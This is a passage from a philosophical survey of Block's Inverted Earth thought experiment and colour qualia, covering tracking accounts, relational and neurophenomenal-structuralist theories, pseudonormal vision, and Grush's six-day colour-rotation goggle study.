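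Bartlett thinks that two other replies also fall short, because they show only that the traveller *might* not notice. Lycan suggested that the change would be too slow for human vision to detect. But surgeons might sharpen an abductee's colour vision before the journey, so that she notices the drift and says so. A change in her body must have caused her to say it, and an opponent of tracking accounts can use that change to explain why things look different to her. Tye pointed out that people recalling an image make something more like a sketch than a photograph, influenced by their present concepts. But someone with a photographic memory would still notice. A tracking theorist needs the change to be undetectable by any possible perceiver, because only the perceiver's relations are supposed to change. If that were so, the speed of the change wouldn't matter, and Bartlett thinks that anyone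 who insists that it must be slow has already conceded that a faster change could be noticed.

Bartlett concludes that the typical-circumstances version is weaker than its critics usually suppose, because it has no support even if Block's argument fails.

This is a little too strong, because support from other cases can justify trusting a theory about a disputed one. The arguments about round tomatoes and inverting corneas don't depend on anyone's judgement about how the sky looks to the traveller. But they support the other tracking accounts equally well, and those accounts don't contradict the traveller's report. So the arguments give no reason to prefer the version on which the sky comes to look different.

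### A lifetime of misperception

Dretske holds that the quality of an experience depends on what the perceiver's senses evolved to indicate. Learning can change a perceiver's beliefs but not what the senses evolved to indicate. The traveller's ancestors evolved under a blue sky, so on this view the state that the yellow sky now causes still represents blue, and the sky still looks blue. The account doesn't need to suppose that the traveller misremembers how the sky used to look. Block's two pairs of experiences also stop being counterexamples, because the experiences of the two skies match in both content and quality, while those of the tomato on Earth and the red grass on Inverted Earth differ in both.

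Tye's 2000 version has the same result without appealing to evolutionary history. Inverting lenses interfere with human vision, so the relevant colours are those the traveller's states would track with the lenses removed.

Both versions imply that the traveller misperceives the colour of almost everything for fifty years, yet never makes a practical mistake because of it. They also imply that the native who has worn lenses since birth has never seen the sky's colour correctly. A tracking theorist could reasonably accept these odd results, since people can live with illusions.

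A stranger consequence of Dretske's reliance on the past is that an accidental molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, formed in a swamp, would have no experiences with any quality at all. Its visual system would have no evolutionary history and hence no function. Dretske accepts this conclusion. Many philosophers reject it because they find it obvious that two people who are the same inside have the same experiences. Pautz also believes that they do, but denies that it is obvious. For centuries people thought that sight worked by rays from the eye that touched things, and on that view the difference between seeing a circle and seeing a square could lie wholly outside the head.

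Pautz does find it counterintuitive that colour qualities should depend on the distant past. Dretske's theory implies that nobody would see red in a universe that had only just come into existence, even if it matched the actual one in every detail for ten seconds. Pautz doesn't think that even this refutes Dretske. A small child can recognise a heart without knowing anything about evolution, yet being a heart plausibly depends on evolutionary history.

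Macpherson's main objection, which applies to Tye's version as well as Dretske's, is that the traveller would be completely wrong about their own present experience, despite being right about the sky. Both philosophers accept that the traveller's *beliefs* come to match those of the neighbours, so that by "blue" the traveller eventually means yellow. When the traveller then says that the sky "looks blue", they express the belief that it looks yellow. But on these theories it still looks blue to them.

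One reply is that people describe their experiences only indirectly. "It looks red to me" might mean "I am having the kind of experience that red things usually cause". Macpherson tests this by imagining a person who moves from Earth into a room where the colours keep changing, while a series of lenses keeps everything looking normal. The person stays in touch with English speakers on Earth by radio. After enough time, red things no longer usually cause any one kind of experience in this person. Yet the person's report that a tomato looks red still seems true.

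Another way to avoid the mismatch is to hold that a person's first language permanently fixes the contents of their colour beliefs. This fails for a child who moves to Inverted Earth, wearing inverting lenses, before learning to speak. The child learns "blue" as a word for yellow, so the mismatch returns.

According to Macpherson, anyone who wants to keep both a tracking account and externalism about belief must hold that colour beliefs get their content from colour experiences. On this view, the traveller still thinks that the sky is blue, and is wrong about the sky but right about how it looks. Macpherson considers this a serious drawback, because it means giving up Putnam's style of argument for colour words.

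Bain accepts this consequence. He points out that philosophers can say experience supplies the content of colour concepts without saying the same of all concepts. There can be fake water, which looks just like water in perfect conditions but isn't, whereas there could not be fake red things in that sense. And people blind from birth do not seem able to acquire sighted people's concept of red merely by deferring to what others call red. If experience does supply the content of colour concepts, then the contents of the traveller's colour experiences and colour concepts either both change on Inverted Earth or both stay the same. Bain takes no side on which happens. He thinks philosophers should first choose a theory of content and then use it to answer the question about the traveller.

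Macpherson's objection is less worrying in Block's amended story, in which the traveller knows about the lenses. A traveller who has chosen to speak the local language can use "blue" for the colour of the sky and still remember what the word meant at home. They could correctly report that the sky is yellow but looks blue in the old sense of the word. Only a traveller who doesn't know, or has forgotten, that there are two languages risks being wrong about their own experience.

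### Lenses that hide the colours

Block's claim that the contents shift relies on an analogy with Twin Earth. Benbaji (2018) rejects that analogy in *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth*. A person who has just arrived on Twin Earth can see the local liquid, even though they mistake it for water. But a person who has just arrived on Inverted Earth is wearing colour-inverting lenses and so, she argues, cannot see the colours of things. She finds it implausible that time alone could fix this. On her view, the contents of the traveller's visual experiences and the meanings of their colour words will never change, however long they stay, so the case doesn't separate quality from content.

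This explains why the comparison with Margaret Thatcher's double in Block's argument seemed stronger for judgements than for experiences. The traveller sees the double's face clearly, and the only open question is whose face it is. But Benbaji thinks the traveller misperceives the colour of the sky. Her position also avoids Macpherson's mismatch, because colour words and colour experiences both keep their old contents.

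The weak point is the claim that the traveller can't see the colours. A perfect sensor swap destroys no information about colour, unlike a dark filter or a black-and-white camera. The traveller can tell apart any two colours that a native without lenses can, and can match paints just as well, so it is unclear in what sense the lenses block the view. Bain's people with inverting corneas have the same optics built into their eyes, and it would be strange to say that none of them has ever seen a colour. One could reply that their corneas are part of a normal eye for their species, whereas the traveller's lenses are not. But that reply depends on the history of the eye, which brings the proposal close to Dretske's.

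### Similar experiences and similar brains

What goes on in the brain gets little weight in any of these disputes. Pautz thinks this neglect is the real mistake in tracking accounts. He offers laboratory evidence that qualities depend on the brain, a claim he thinks Block simply assumed.

His clearest example, in *Experiences Are Representations*, involves three smells. Citral and R-limonene both smell of citrus, while R-carvone smells of mint. But R-limonene is closer in chemical structure to R-carvone than to citral. If the quality of a smell were just the chemical property it registers, R-limonene should smell more like R-carvone than like citral. Pautz cites a 2009 brain-imaging study by James Howard and colleagues, in which odours that people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, an area that processes smell.

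| Pair | Chemical structure | Smell | Pattern in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-limonene and citral | Less alike | More alike | More alike |
| R-limonene and R-carvone | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |

Colours show the same mismatch. A blue ball looks more like purple grapes than like a green leaf, but its reflectance is, if anything, closer to the leaf's. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger measured patterns of activity in the visual area V4 and found that these do match how similar the colours look. The same goes for hearing. The syllables "da" and "ta" differ in the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vibration in the vocal folds. If an experimenter lengthens this delay steadily, listeners keep hearing "da" until about 30 milliseconds and then abruptly hear "ta". The brain's response also changes abruptly, even though the sound changes steadily.

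For colour, there is also a theory of how the brain might produce the pattern. In *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* (2006), Pautz uses a simple version of this *opponent-process theory*. The visual system adds and subtracts the signals from the eye's three types of cone to make a red-green channel and a yellow-blue channel, each of which can fire above or below its resting rate. Light that drives the red-green channel to +0.6 and the yellow-blue channel to −0.4 should give an experience that is 60% reddish and 40% bluish, a purple. Nobody ordinarily sees a reddish green, because a channel can't fire above and below its resting rate at once. Pautz admits this is oversimplified. Researchers have found neurons that roughly fit the two channels, but their activity doesn't match the predicted curves, and cells in the visual cortex don't fall neatly into two classes.

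To turn these correlations into an argument, Pautz imagines a twin from another human-like species. The twin's receptors respond to the same chemical properties as yours, but the wiring behind them evolved differently. In the twin's brain, the pattern for R-limonene is closer to the pattern for R-carvone, and the twin sorts R-limonene with the minty smells. Pautz concludes that it smells minty to the twin and citrus-like to you. But if quality depends only on the external property that a state registers, you and the twin should have the same smell experience, because you register the same property. This case reverses Inverted Earth, where the brains match and the surroundings differ.

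A defender of tracking accounts can question what "similar" means. Davies (2014) points out in *The Inscrutability of Colour Similarity* that whether two things count as similar depends heavily on context, and that the usual arguments from colour similarity don't control for this. Two reflectances with very different curves may still affect the cones of a human eye in similar ways. If similarity in their effect on the cones is the relevant kind, the mismatch with experience may be much smaller than it looks. But this doesn't fully answer the case of the twin, whose receptors respond as yours do and whose wiring differs only beyond the receptors. To conclude that the twin's colour qualities differ from yours, the theorist would have to measure similarity by the perceiver's own later processing, which means that the brain helps to fix the quality after all.

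Brewer, who defends *naive realism*, the view that perception simply acquaints people with the qualities of external things, suggested another reply to Pautz. If there are objective similarities between the smells of things, we would expect evolution to give people brain states that mirror them. Externalists should then expect brain states to match experience. This reply treats smells and colours as real qualities that things have in addition to their chemistry and reflectances. Most tracking theorists can't use it, because they identify colours with reflectances and smells with chemical properties.

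Pautz's evidence therefore tells against a pure tracking account, on which the external property alone fixes colour experience. It has less bearing on the three residents. In the 2006 paper, he says that the evidence gives internal processing *a* role in fixing colour experience but does not by itself show that people with identical brains have identical experiences. To reach that further claim, he argues that it is simplest to let the brain fix everything. All of his data are compatible with a mixed account, on which the brain fixes how a perceiver's qualities resemble one another and history fixes which external colours they represent.

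The data also concern only similarities, and a perfect exchange of blue with yellow and red with green would leave every similarity unchanged. If the traveller's blue is closer to purple than to green, the yellow that replaced it would be closer to the replacement for purple than to the replacement for green. Brain patterns may explain why blue looks more like purple than like green, but they don't yet explain why the traveller's state behind the lenses has the quality of blue.

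## Colour qualities defined by their place among other colours

On a relational account, there is nothing to explain about colour qualities beyond their similarities to one another. Blue is the quality that lies close to purple, further from green and further still from yellow, and a complete list of such relations would settle which quality it is. Rosenthal has been developing such a theory since 1991, from an idea he also finds in the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine. If he is right, an experimenter can find out which colour qualities a creature has without asking how anything looks to it.

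### From barely different stimuli to qualities

Suppose an experimenter shows someone two identical orange patches and slowly makes one redder. The smallest change the person can detect is a *just noticeable difference*, or JND. Because perception is noisy, experimenters define it statistically, for instance as the change a person notices on half of the trials. The experimenter then starts again from the redder patch, finds the next step, and continues in every direction in which the colour can vary. When a further change produces something the person can't see at all, the experimenter has reached an edge of the space.

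This gives a map of stimuli. To turn it into a map of qualities, Rosenthal uses the principle that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities in that person. So each distinguishable stimulus has its own quality, and the qualities have the same order as the stimuli. How similar two qualities are depends on how many JNDs separate their stimuli. If a person can make out 30 steps between orange and red but 90 between orange and green, the quality of orange is more like that of red than that of green for that person.

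It would be much quicker to ask people which colours look alike. Researchers often show three samples at a time, ask which two are more similar, and have a computer work out a map that fits the answers. Rosenthal accepts this as a shortcut but doesn't want the theory to depend on it. People are slower and less accurate when they match colours by how they look than when they match the colours of the objects themselves. They can also discriminate colours more finely than they judge them. In experiments Diana Raffman reported in 2011, participants judged two slightly different colours to be identical but still registered the difference in a matching task. The JND method also works for animals, which can learn to respond differently to different stimuli.

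The finished map lists the qualities a person can have, but it doesn't predict which of them a given stimulus will cause. For example, a grey banana can look yellow to people who know what colour bananas are. Rosenthal says such cases are no problem for him because he only wants to establish the person's full range of qualities.

### The traveller's place, and what marks it

Block's traveller could take these tests before and after the journey. At home, the blue of the sky might be 40 steps from the purple of heather and 70 from the green of the lawn. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow, the heather is a yellowish green and the lawn is red. But the lenses reverse the swap, so the traveller's visual system receives the same signals as at home, and the traveller counts the same 40 and 70 steps. The state that the sky causes keeps its place among the traveller's other states. A relational account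 therefore implies that the sky still looks blue to the traveller, both on the first morning and after fifty years.

However, the map of stimuli has changed, because yellow samples now occupy the places where blue ones used to be. Whether this matters depends on which of two ways we read Rosenthal's theory. He builds the order of qualities from discriminations among external properties. On an *external reading*, those properties help make each quality the one it is, while on an *internal reading* they only help the experimenter find its place in the order.

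Much of the 2025 paper supports the external reading. Rosenthal describes the quality involved in seeing red as "that mental property which enables us to pick out physically red objects". He calls the tie between mental qualities and perception constitutive. Citing his 2005 book, he also holds that each quality represents the property at the corresponding place on the map of stimulus properties.

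Taken literally, the external reading implies that the traveller's colour qualities would change as soon as the lenses went in, because Rosenthal tests what a person can discriminate at a particular time. With the lenses in, the state that enables the traveller to pick out red things is the one that green things used to cause, so it would have the quality of red. The traveller would wake up under a sky that looked yellow and notice no difference. Rosenthal could add that only normal conditions count, but he would then have to say which conditions are normal, and he would face the same choices as a tracking theorist.

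Other passages support the internal reading. Rosenthal says that a quality's unique location in a space of *qualities* makes it that quality and no other. He starts with stimuli for a practical reason, which is that an experimenter can control which stimulus a person sees but not which quality it causes. He also allows a quality to occur without its usual stimulus, as the grey banana example shows.

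His remarks on inversion support the same conclusion. He argues that if a quality space had an axis of symmetry, the relations on one side would be identical to those on the other, so the qualities would be identical too, and the space would in effect fold over on itself. This makes sense only if external properties don't help determine which quality is which. If they did, a red quality and a green one on opposite sides of the axis would still differ, because they pick out different objects.

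The folding argument conflicts with Rosenthal's principle, though. A person with a symmetrical colour space could still tell red from green, and he says that people can do this only if the two colours produce different qualities. A better conclusion is that a symmetrical space contains two places that we cannot distinguish by their relations alone.

The internal reading also fits badly with Rosenthal's claim that a quality's barely discriminable neighbours are enough to individuate it. Nearly every colour quality has neighbours one step away in several directions. Unless the theory includes the stimuli, this local pattern is much the same for orange as for turquoise, and only their positions on the whole map distinguish them. Rosenthal rejects as "unfounded" the holistic view that each quality depends on its relations to all the others, but he seems to need that view if his theory leaves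 out external properties.

### A ring of colours in the brain

Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) accept the holism in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. Their position, *neurophenomenal structuralism*, combines the assumptions that an experience's place in a structure makes it the experience it is and that the brain mirrors that structure. One consequence is that people with red-green colour blindness experience every colour differently from other people, even the blues and yellows they can tell apart, because their whole colour space has a different shape.

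Several brain states can mirror one colour quality, since people go on seeing colours as before after some of their neurons have died. But every quality must have at least one brain state, and the relations among brain states must match those among qualities. If red is closer to orange than to green, the brain states for red must be closer, in some respect, to those for orange than to those for green. In mathematical terms, there is a *surjective homomorphism* from brain states to qualities, a mapping that reaches every quality and preserves the relations. Brain activity that lacks the structure of colour experience may accompany that experience, but on this view it cannot be its basis.

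Fink and colleagues illustrate how this would work in a laboratory with a brain-imaging study, Brouwer and Heeger's (2009) *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*. Brouwer and Heeger scanned five people while they looked at eight colours. The colours were evenly spaced around a circle in CIELAB, a colour space meant to make equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences. All eight had the same lightness and the same distance from grey. Each colour appeared for 1.5 seconds at a time as a pattern of slowly drifting rings. To keep their attention constant, the participants watched a stream of letters in the centre and pressed a button whenever a black K followed a white one.

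Brouwer and Heeger trained a program on all but one of the scanning runs and had it identify the colours in the remaining run. With data from all five people combined, the program was right 93% of the time from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 32% of the time from activity in MT+, an area that responds strongly to motion. Chance would give 12.5%.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each pattern of activity as a point on a plane. In two areas, V4 and VO1, the points for neighbouring colours lay next to each other, reproducing the circle of colours. The circle did not appear in V1, although guesses based on V1 activity had been the most accurate. They also tested whether a model of colour tuning could identify a colour missing from its training data. The model's accuracy fell from 81% for familiar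 colours to 45% for new ones when it used V1 activity, but did not drop significantly when it used V4 activity.

So an area can carry a lot of information about which colour a person is seeing without arranging the colours as the person does. Fink and colleagues conclude that V1 is probably only a correlate of colour experience and that V4 is the best current candidate for its basis. But VO1 passed the same test, so the comparison doesn't single out V4. They also say that MT+ doesn't process colour at all, which goes slightly beyond the data because 32% is well above chance, though the result was significant in only one or two individual participants.

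A ring is also very symmetrical. Brouwer and Heeger scored each area by checking whether the two patterns nearest to each colour's pattern belonged to that colour's two neighbours on the circle. The score would be the same if all eight labels were moved one place round the ring or reflected across it. Rotations and reflections give 16 such labellings, counting the original. The ring in V4 therefore doesn't show which of its points is red. The researchers know that only because they know which stimulus they presented, so they are again using an external property to identify the point.

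In *Neurophenomenal structuralism. A philosophical agenda for a structuralist neuroscience of consciousness*, Lyre (2022) goes further than the joint paper, which is mainly about method. He holds that an experience's quality is wholly relational and that this rules out inverted qualities. He also thinks structuralists need people's similarity judgements, because just-noticeable differences (JNDs) only compare stimuli in pairs and so can't put experiences in order. This objection to Rosenthal's use of JNDs is weak, because comparisons between neighbours can be chained into an order, just as a railway map can be drawn from a list of which stations are adjacent.

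The traveller's brain has the same structure on both planets because it is the same brain, so on Lyre's view the sky keeps its colour quality for the traveller. Block would agree about the traveller, but he also thinks the sky looks different to a native with ordinary eyes. In a colour space with perfect half-turn symmetry, blue and yellow would have exactly matching relations to other colours, and a structuralist could not say how they differ. Structuralists can answer that human colour space is too asymmetrical for an inversion to go undetected.

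### The same place by which measure?

Whether a swap leaves a colour in a matching place depends on how one measures similarity. The simplest measure for digital images is the straight-line distance between two colours' red, green and blue values. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), and yellow, (255, 255, 0), differ only in the green channel, so they are 255 apart. Exchanging red and blue turns this pair into blue, (0, 0, 255), and cyan, (0, 255, 255), which are also 255 apart. The exchange preserves the distance between any two colours, because it only reorders the three channel differences used to calculate it.

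Other measures give a different result. On a standard screen, red has a CIE lightness of about 53 and yellow about 97, a difference of 44, while blue has about 32 and cyan about 91, a difference of 59. The full CIELAB distance also includes hue and saturation.

| Measure | Red to yellow | Blue to cyan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in RGB values | 255 | 255 |
| Difference in CIE lightness | 44 | 59 |
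| Distance in CIELAB | 114 | 169 |

By RGB distance, then, blue occupies the same kind of place as red. By either CIE measure it does not.

In an example of Lyre's, three objects that are all equally far apart can't be distinguished by their distances. If the distances are 3, 4 and 5 metres, each object has a unique pair of distances to the other two, and these alone identify it. In RGB values, pure red, green and blue form an equilateral triangle with sides of about 361. In CIELAB, red is about 171 from green and 176 from blue, while green and blue are 259 apart, so red is the corner where the two shorter sides meet. Exchanging red and blue would change the distances between the colours a lot, but exchanging green and blue would barely change them.

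Rosenthal can choose a measure on principle, by counting the perceiver's own just-noticeable differences (JNDs). RGB distance describes a file format, and human eyes don't discriminate colours by it. The choice is harder for Fink and colleagues, who admit that different laboratory methods give slightly different colour spaces and accept that colour spaces exist relative to a method. Brouwer and Heeger repeated their comparison in 2013 with another colour space, and V4 again matched best, which is reassuring. But how red looks to someone surely doesn't depend on a laboratory's method. If the methods disagree, a structuralist about the qualities themselves has to say which one gives the right structure.

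### Any structure fits anything

An older objection to structuralism applies even after one has chosen a structure. Red, yellow, green and blue form a ring in which each colour is next to two others. A teaspoon, the Moon, last Tuesday and the number 7 have exactly the same structure if we call the teaspoon and the Moon "adjacent", and likewise the Moon and Tuesday, Tuesday and 7, and 7 and the teaspoon.

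We can give any collection with enough items the same structure as the colours by pairing each colour with an item and defining a new relation that holds between two items whenever the original relation holds between their colours. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman used this argument against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that people can infer only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if people know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, they know only how many things it contains.

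The neural version faces the same problem. If any relation among brain states counts, every area with enough different states mirrors colour space, including MT+. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, thinks the problem is most serious for theories that cover animals or machines. A researcher can use words to point out to people which relation among their experiences a theory is about, but has only the abstract structure to go on with creatures that don't share our language.

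Structuralists therefore have to restrict the relations. Lyre follows Russell, who wrote to Newman that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between perceptions and the rest of the world. If someone taps your arm in two places, one after the other, two separate nerve fibres fire in the same order. The spacing and order of the taps carry over into the nervous system, although the nerves don't transmit the mechanical force.

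This works better for touch than for colour, because red is not to the left of orange or earlier than it. Lyre tries to extend the answer through overlaps between the senses, as when a black surface in sunlight looks dark and feels hot. That might connect lightness with something outside vision, but it is less clear how it would help distinguish two hues of equal lightness. Kleiner points out that Lyre's answer is about how a brain can represent the world, whereas Newman's problem also affects what scientists claim about experience.

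Chalmers (2012), in *Phenomenal Structuralism*, suggests counting only the natural or fundamental dimensions of experience. Brightness would presumably qualify, but an arbitrary rule that assigned a number to each experience would not. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that structuralists must also consider the computational context of brain activity, because that context determines the activity's dimensions.

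Kleiner's own answer is that something in experience must correspond to the relation. When a person sees two similar shades of red, they may also experience the similarity. If both shades change but remain just as similar, the experienced similarity should remain, and if one of them turns green, it should disappear. A theorist who claims that experience has a certain structure must therefore find a feature of experience that remains under changes that preserve the structure and disappears under all others. No such feature corresponds to a stipulated relation, such as the one between the teaspoon and the Moon. Kleiner concedes that the changes that preserve a structure may not determine it completely.

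This restriction relies on relations that people experience, and Rosenthal designed his theory to do without them. But his theory already restricts the relations to one, whether a creature can tell two stimuli apart, which experimenters can test in a laboratory. For colour this is the most convincing of the answers, although it refers to stimuli again and so reopens the question of whether they help to fix the quality.

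Kleiner says that William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup instead take Newman's problem to show that consciousness must have intrinsic qualities.

### Six labellings and what fills the places

Even with a well-chosen relation, a symmetrical structure doesn't fully determine which colour quality is which, and channel permutations help to specify what it leaves undetermined. The six permutations form a mathematical *group*, which means that performing one after another always gives one of the six, and each is undone by one of the six.

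Imagine a twin whose colour qualities are yours with red and blue exchanged, but who talks and acts just as you do. When you both look at a tomato, your quality corresponds to (200, 40, 30) and your twin's to (30, 40, 200), and you both call it "red". Someone now asks you both to picture the scene with reds turned green, greens turned blue and blues turned red. If you both performed this cycle on your actual qualities, you would get (30, 200, 40), a green, and your twin would get (200, 30, 40), a red. But your twin calls that quality "blue", so you would describe the pictured tomato differently, which would reveal the exchange.

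To keep the exchange hidden, your twin has to perform the opposite cycle, which turns (30, 40, 200) into (40, 200, 30), a green. So the two of you can share only operations that give the same result whether the exchange comes before or after them, which mathematicians call *equivariant*. Halving all three numbers is equivariant because it treats the channels alike, but cycling the channels is not.

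If all six permutations could stay hidden in this way, the shared operations could not treat any channel as special. They could still respond to facts that are the same under all six labellings, such as that one of the tomato's numbers is much higher than the other two, or that the tomato and a fire engine are highest in the same channel. A sceptic can conclude that no fact singles out one labelling as the true one. The sceptic adds that once we have described everything you and your twin can do with colours, we have no reason to believe in a further difference between you.

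The argument assumes that the red, green and blue channels are interchangeable. They are when colour differences are measured by RGB distance, but in CIELAB none of the five possible reorderings preserves all the distances between red, green and blue. For human perceivers, then, the structure of distances between colours favours one labelling.

If the channels are interchangeable, it follows only that the structure doesn't determine the labelling. The qualities that fill the places may still differ. Chalmers makes this point with three coordinates for a colour experience. Pure red is at (1, 0, 1) if the axes are redness, blueness and brightness, in that order, and pure blue is at (1, 0, 1) if the first two axes are swapped. Someone who knows that an experience is at (1, 0, 1), but not the order of the axes, can't tell whether it is an experience of red or of blue.

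Chalmers also appeals to Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He argues that she could learn every structural fact about the experience of seeing roses and still not know what it is like. A structuralist can reply that the structure leaves nothing out, and Chalmers thinks this is their most consistent reply. But then the group argument gives them no independent support, because only someone who already believes that structure is everything can infer "there is nothing to determine" from "the structure doesn't determine which quality is where".

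The traveller's case cannot settle whether a colour quality is defined by its relations to other colours or by its intrinsic nature. The traveller's brain has the same states on both planets, related to one another in the same ways, so both accounts imply that the sky still looks blue. Separating the accounts would require a case in which the states' intrinsic nature changed but their relations did not, or the reverse.

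## Eyes and brains with swapped or rotated input

Vision scientists have predicted from the genetics of colour blindness that some people may have their brain states for red and green exchanged, while the relations among those states stay the same. Researchers have also used a camera and goggles to rotate the colours that two adults saw, and have redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards a part of the brain that normally handles sound. These changes alter what the brain receives, because the world's colours stay the same. On Inverted Earth, the traveller's lenses cancel out the world's swapped colours, so the brain's input is unchanged.

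### Exchanged pigments in the eye

The eye's three types of cone respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths, and each type normally contains its own pigment. As Ross explains in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* (1999), the red-green channel of opponent-process theory compares the output of the long-wave (L) cones with that of the middle-wave (M) cones. Suppose the light from a tomato produces an output of 0.7 in cones with the long-wave pigment and 0.4 in cones with the middle-wave pigment. The difference is +0.3, which signals red. Grass might produce 0.4 and 0.5, a difference of −0.1, which signals green.

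In some people with red-green colour blindness, the L cones contain the middle-wave pigment. In others, the M cones contain the long-wave pigment. Either way, both types of cone give the same output, so the difference is always zero and the person can't tell red from green. Someone who inherited both changes would have all three pigments, but the long-wave and middle-wave pigments would be in each other's cones. This hypothetical condition is called *pseudonormal vision*. If everything behind the cones were wired as usual, the tomato would give −0.3 and the grass +0.1. The yellow-blue channel would work normally, because it adds the L and M outputs together before comparing them with the short-wave cones. The exchange would be a sensor swap present from birth, with much the same effect as exchanging the red and green channels of a photograph.

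Piantanida estimated in 1974 that about 14 in 10,000 males have pseudonormal vision. Such a man could tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones and would have learned to call the ripe ones "red" like everyone else, so ordinary tests of colour vision would not identify him. Nobody had found a case when Ross wrote, and no confirmed case seems to have appeared since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes it as unlikely that anyone's reds and greens are inverted in this way.

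The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in *Pseudonormal vision* (1996) that the hypothesis of pseudonormal vision is a problem for many theories of mind even if no pseudonormal people exist. In colour science, a positive signal in the red-green channel codes for red and a negative one for green. A pseudonormal man's signals are reversed, so he should see green where other people see red, although he behaves just as they do. Many functionalists have to call this description false or incoherent. Nida-Rümelin proposes that a philosophical theory should not rule out any hypothesis that colour scientists accept or seriously consider. She thinks failing this test is a serious objection to a theory, though not enough to refute it.

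Ross replies that inferring reversed experiences from reversed signals assumes that physiology determines colour quality. A tracking theorist can say that in a pseudonormal man a negative signal registers red. Nida-Rümelin had anticipated this reply and objected that the brain has no access to what caused the signal, so it would be mysterious how the same signal could be an experience of red in one man and of green in another. Ross answers that this objection excludes tracking accounts without arguing against them. He is right that a hypothesis remains open to philosophical criticism even if vision scientists take it seriously. We can predict from the science of cones that a pseudonormal man would discriminate colours normally, but predicting his sensations requires a further premise about what sensations depend on.

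Ross cites Dretske as someone who could reply this way, but Dretske's theory doesn't clearly support the reply. If evolution gave the negative signal the function of indicating green, a pseudonormal man would misperceive every tomato as green. The reply works better on the typical-circumstances version of the tracking account, since red things have caused negative signals throughout this man's life.

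Another objection to the argument is that a visual system that develops with exchanged pigments may not be wired as usual. There is evidence that the retina's red-green circuits develop without regard to which pigment a cone contains. The visual system might then have to identify from their signals which cells respond more to long wavelengths. In that case, a cone with the middle-wave pigment is an M cone, and a "pseudonormal" man has ordinary colour vision.

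Later stages of processing can adapt too. People differ a lot in their ratio of L to M cones, and the cortex uses visual experience to compensate. Ophthalmology Times' *Mammalian brain shows remarkable plasticity* (2009) describes mice, genetically engineered to have better colour vision, that could immediately tell apart colours no other mouse can. These findings make the objection more plausible, but rebalancing a channel is a much smaller change than reversing it, and the mice's behaviour can't show how a new signal looks to them.

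Suppose someone did find a pseudonormal man whose wiring was ordinary. He would presumably count about as many just-noticeable differences from tomato red to orange, and from tomato red to grass green, as anyone else. On a relational account that uses this measure, the tomato's quality would have its usual place in his quality space, so the tomato would look red to him. The typical-circumstances version of the tracking account gives the same result. Both accounts would therefore conflict with the view that the signal itself fixes the quality, but the case could not show which of the two is right.

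### Six days with rotated colours

In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum* (2015), Grush, Jaswal and colleagues performed the sensor swap outside the eye. A video camera on a bicycle helmet fed a laptop, which rotated every hue by 120 degrees and sent the picture to sealed goggles. Red things looked blue, blue things green and green things red. This rotation corresponds to one of the two cycles of the colour channels, the one that turns the tomato pixel (200, 40, 30) into (40, 30, 200).

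Only two people wore the equipment, and both co-wrote the paper. Rick Grush wore it in sessions of several hours over a week. Justin Knoepfler wore it continuously for six days, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark with his eyes closed. The researchers ran most of their tests before the rotation, at its start, near its end and afterwards. Both men wore the goggles for all of these tests, so that effects of the camera and screen would not be mistaken for effects of the rotation. The researchers describe the work as something like a pilot study.

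At first both men lost *colour constancy*, the ability to see a surface as keeping its colour when the light or the viewing angle changes. Switching on the light in Grush's office normally made no visible difference, but now it changed the hue of everything in the room. A wooden block changed colour as he turned it. One likely reason is that the equipment rotated the colour of the light along with the colours of the surfaces. Daylight varies mainly between bluish and yellowish, and it would have turned these tints into green and magenta.

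Constancy returned within a few days. When Knoepfler took the equipment off, he had lost constancy for normal colours, and he spent several minutes flipping a light switch while nobody else in the room noticed any change. His normal constancy came back within hours. Grush, who had kept switching between rotated and normal colours, ended up with constancy for both. These results come from the wearers' own reports, as the researchers did not run controlled tests of constancy.

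The colours themselves did not return to normal. Both men said until the end that stop signs looked blue, the sky green and broccoli red.

Their use of colour words improved much more than this. Both men practised by following instructions to build things from coloured blocks, which the instructions named by their real colours. They soon found it easy to pick up the green block, which looked red to them, when asked for it, but it still felt like a quick translation. Knoepfler also took a *Stroop test*, in which people name the colour of the letters in a word and are usually slower when the word names a different colour. If "red" had become directly linked to things that now looked blue, the pattern of delays should have changed. The researchers found no significant effect in either direction.

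Both men also rated photographs of food and of women from 1 to 10. The table gives their average ratings as standard deviations above or below each man's normal average.

| Photographs | Before | Start of rotation | End of rotation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing dishes | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| Unappealing dishes | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| More attractive women | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
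| Less attractive women | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

The rotation made nearly all food look revolting. Knoepfler wrote in his diary that spinach had turned "a glossy, poisonous red". By the end, ratings of the unappealing dishes had recovered completely and ratings of the appealing ones about halfway. Ratings of women changed much less, perhaps because attractiveness depends more on structure than on colour.

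The last test concerned *memory colour*, the effect that makes a grey picture of a banana look yellow. People who adjust such a picture until it looks grey tend to leave it slightly bluish. (Psychologists disagree about whether such effects change how a picture looks or only how people judge it.) A technical problem spoiled Grush's data. Knoepfler's "grey" pictures were on average 3.5% saturated in the direction opposite to the object's usual colour before the rotation, and only 0.5% afterwards. The effect shrank even for objects he had not seen through the goggles, such as fire engines.

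This could mean that Knoepfler's old associations had weakened or that he was forming new ones. Grush and colleagues see a hint of new ones in his results for broccoli, which he set slightly too green before the rotation and even greener afterwards. But they could not explain why he set it too green before the rotation, so the greener setting afterwards is weak evidence.

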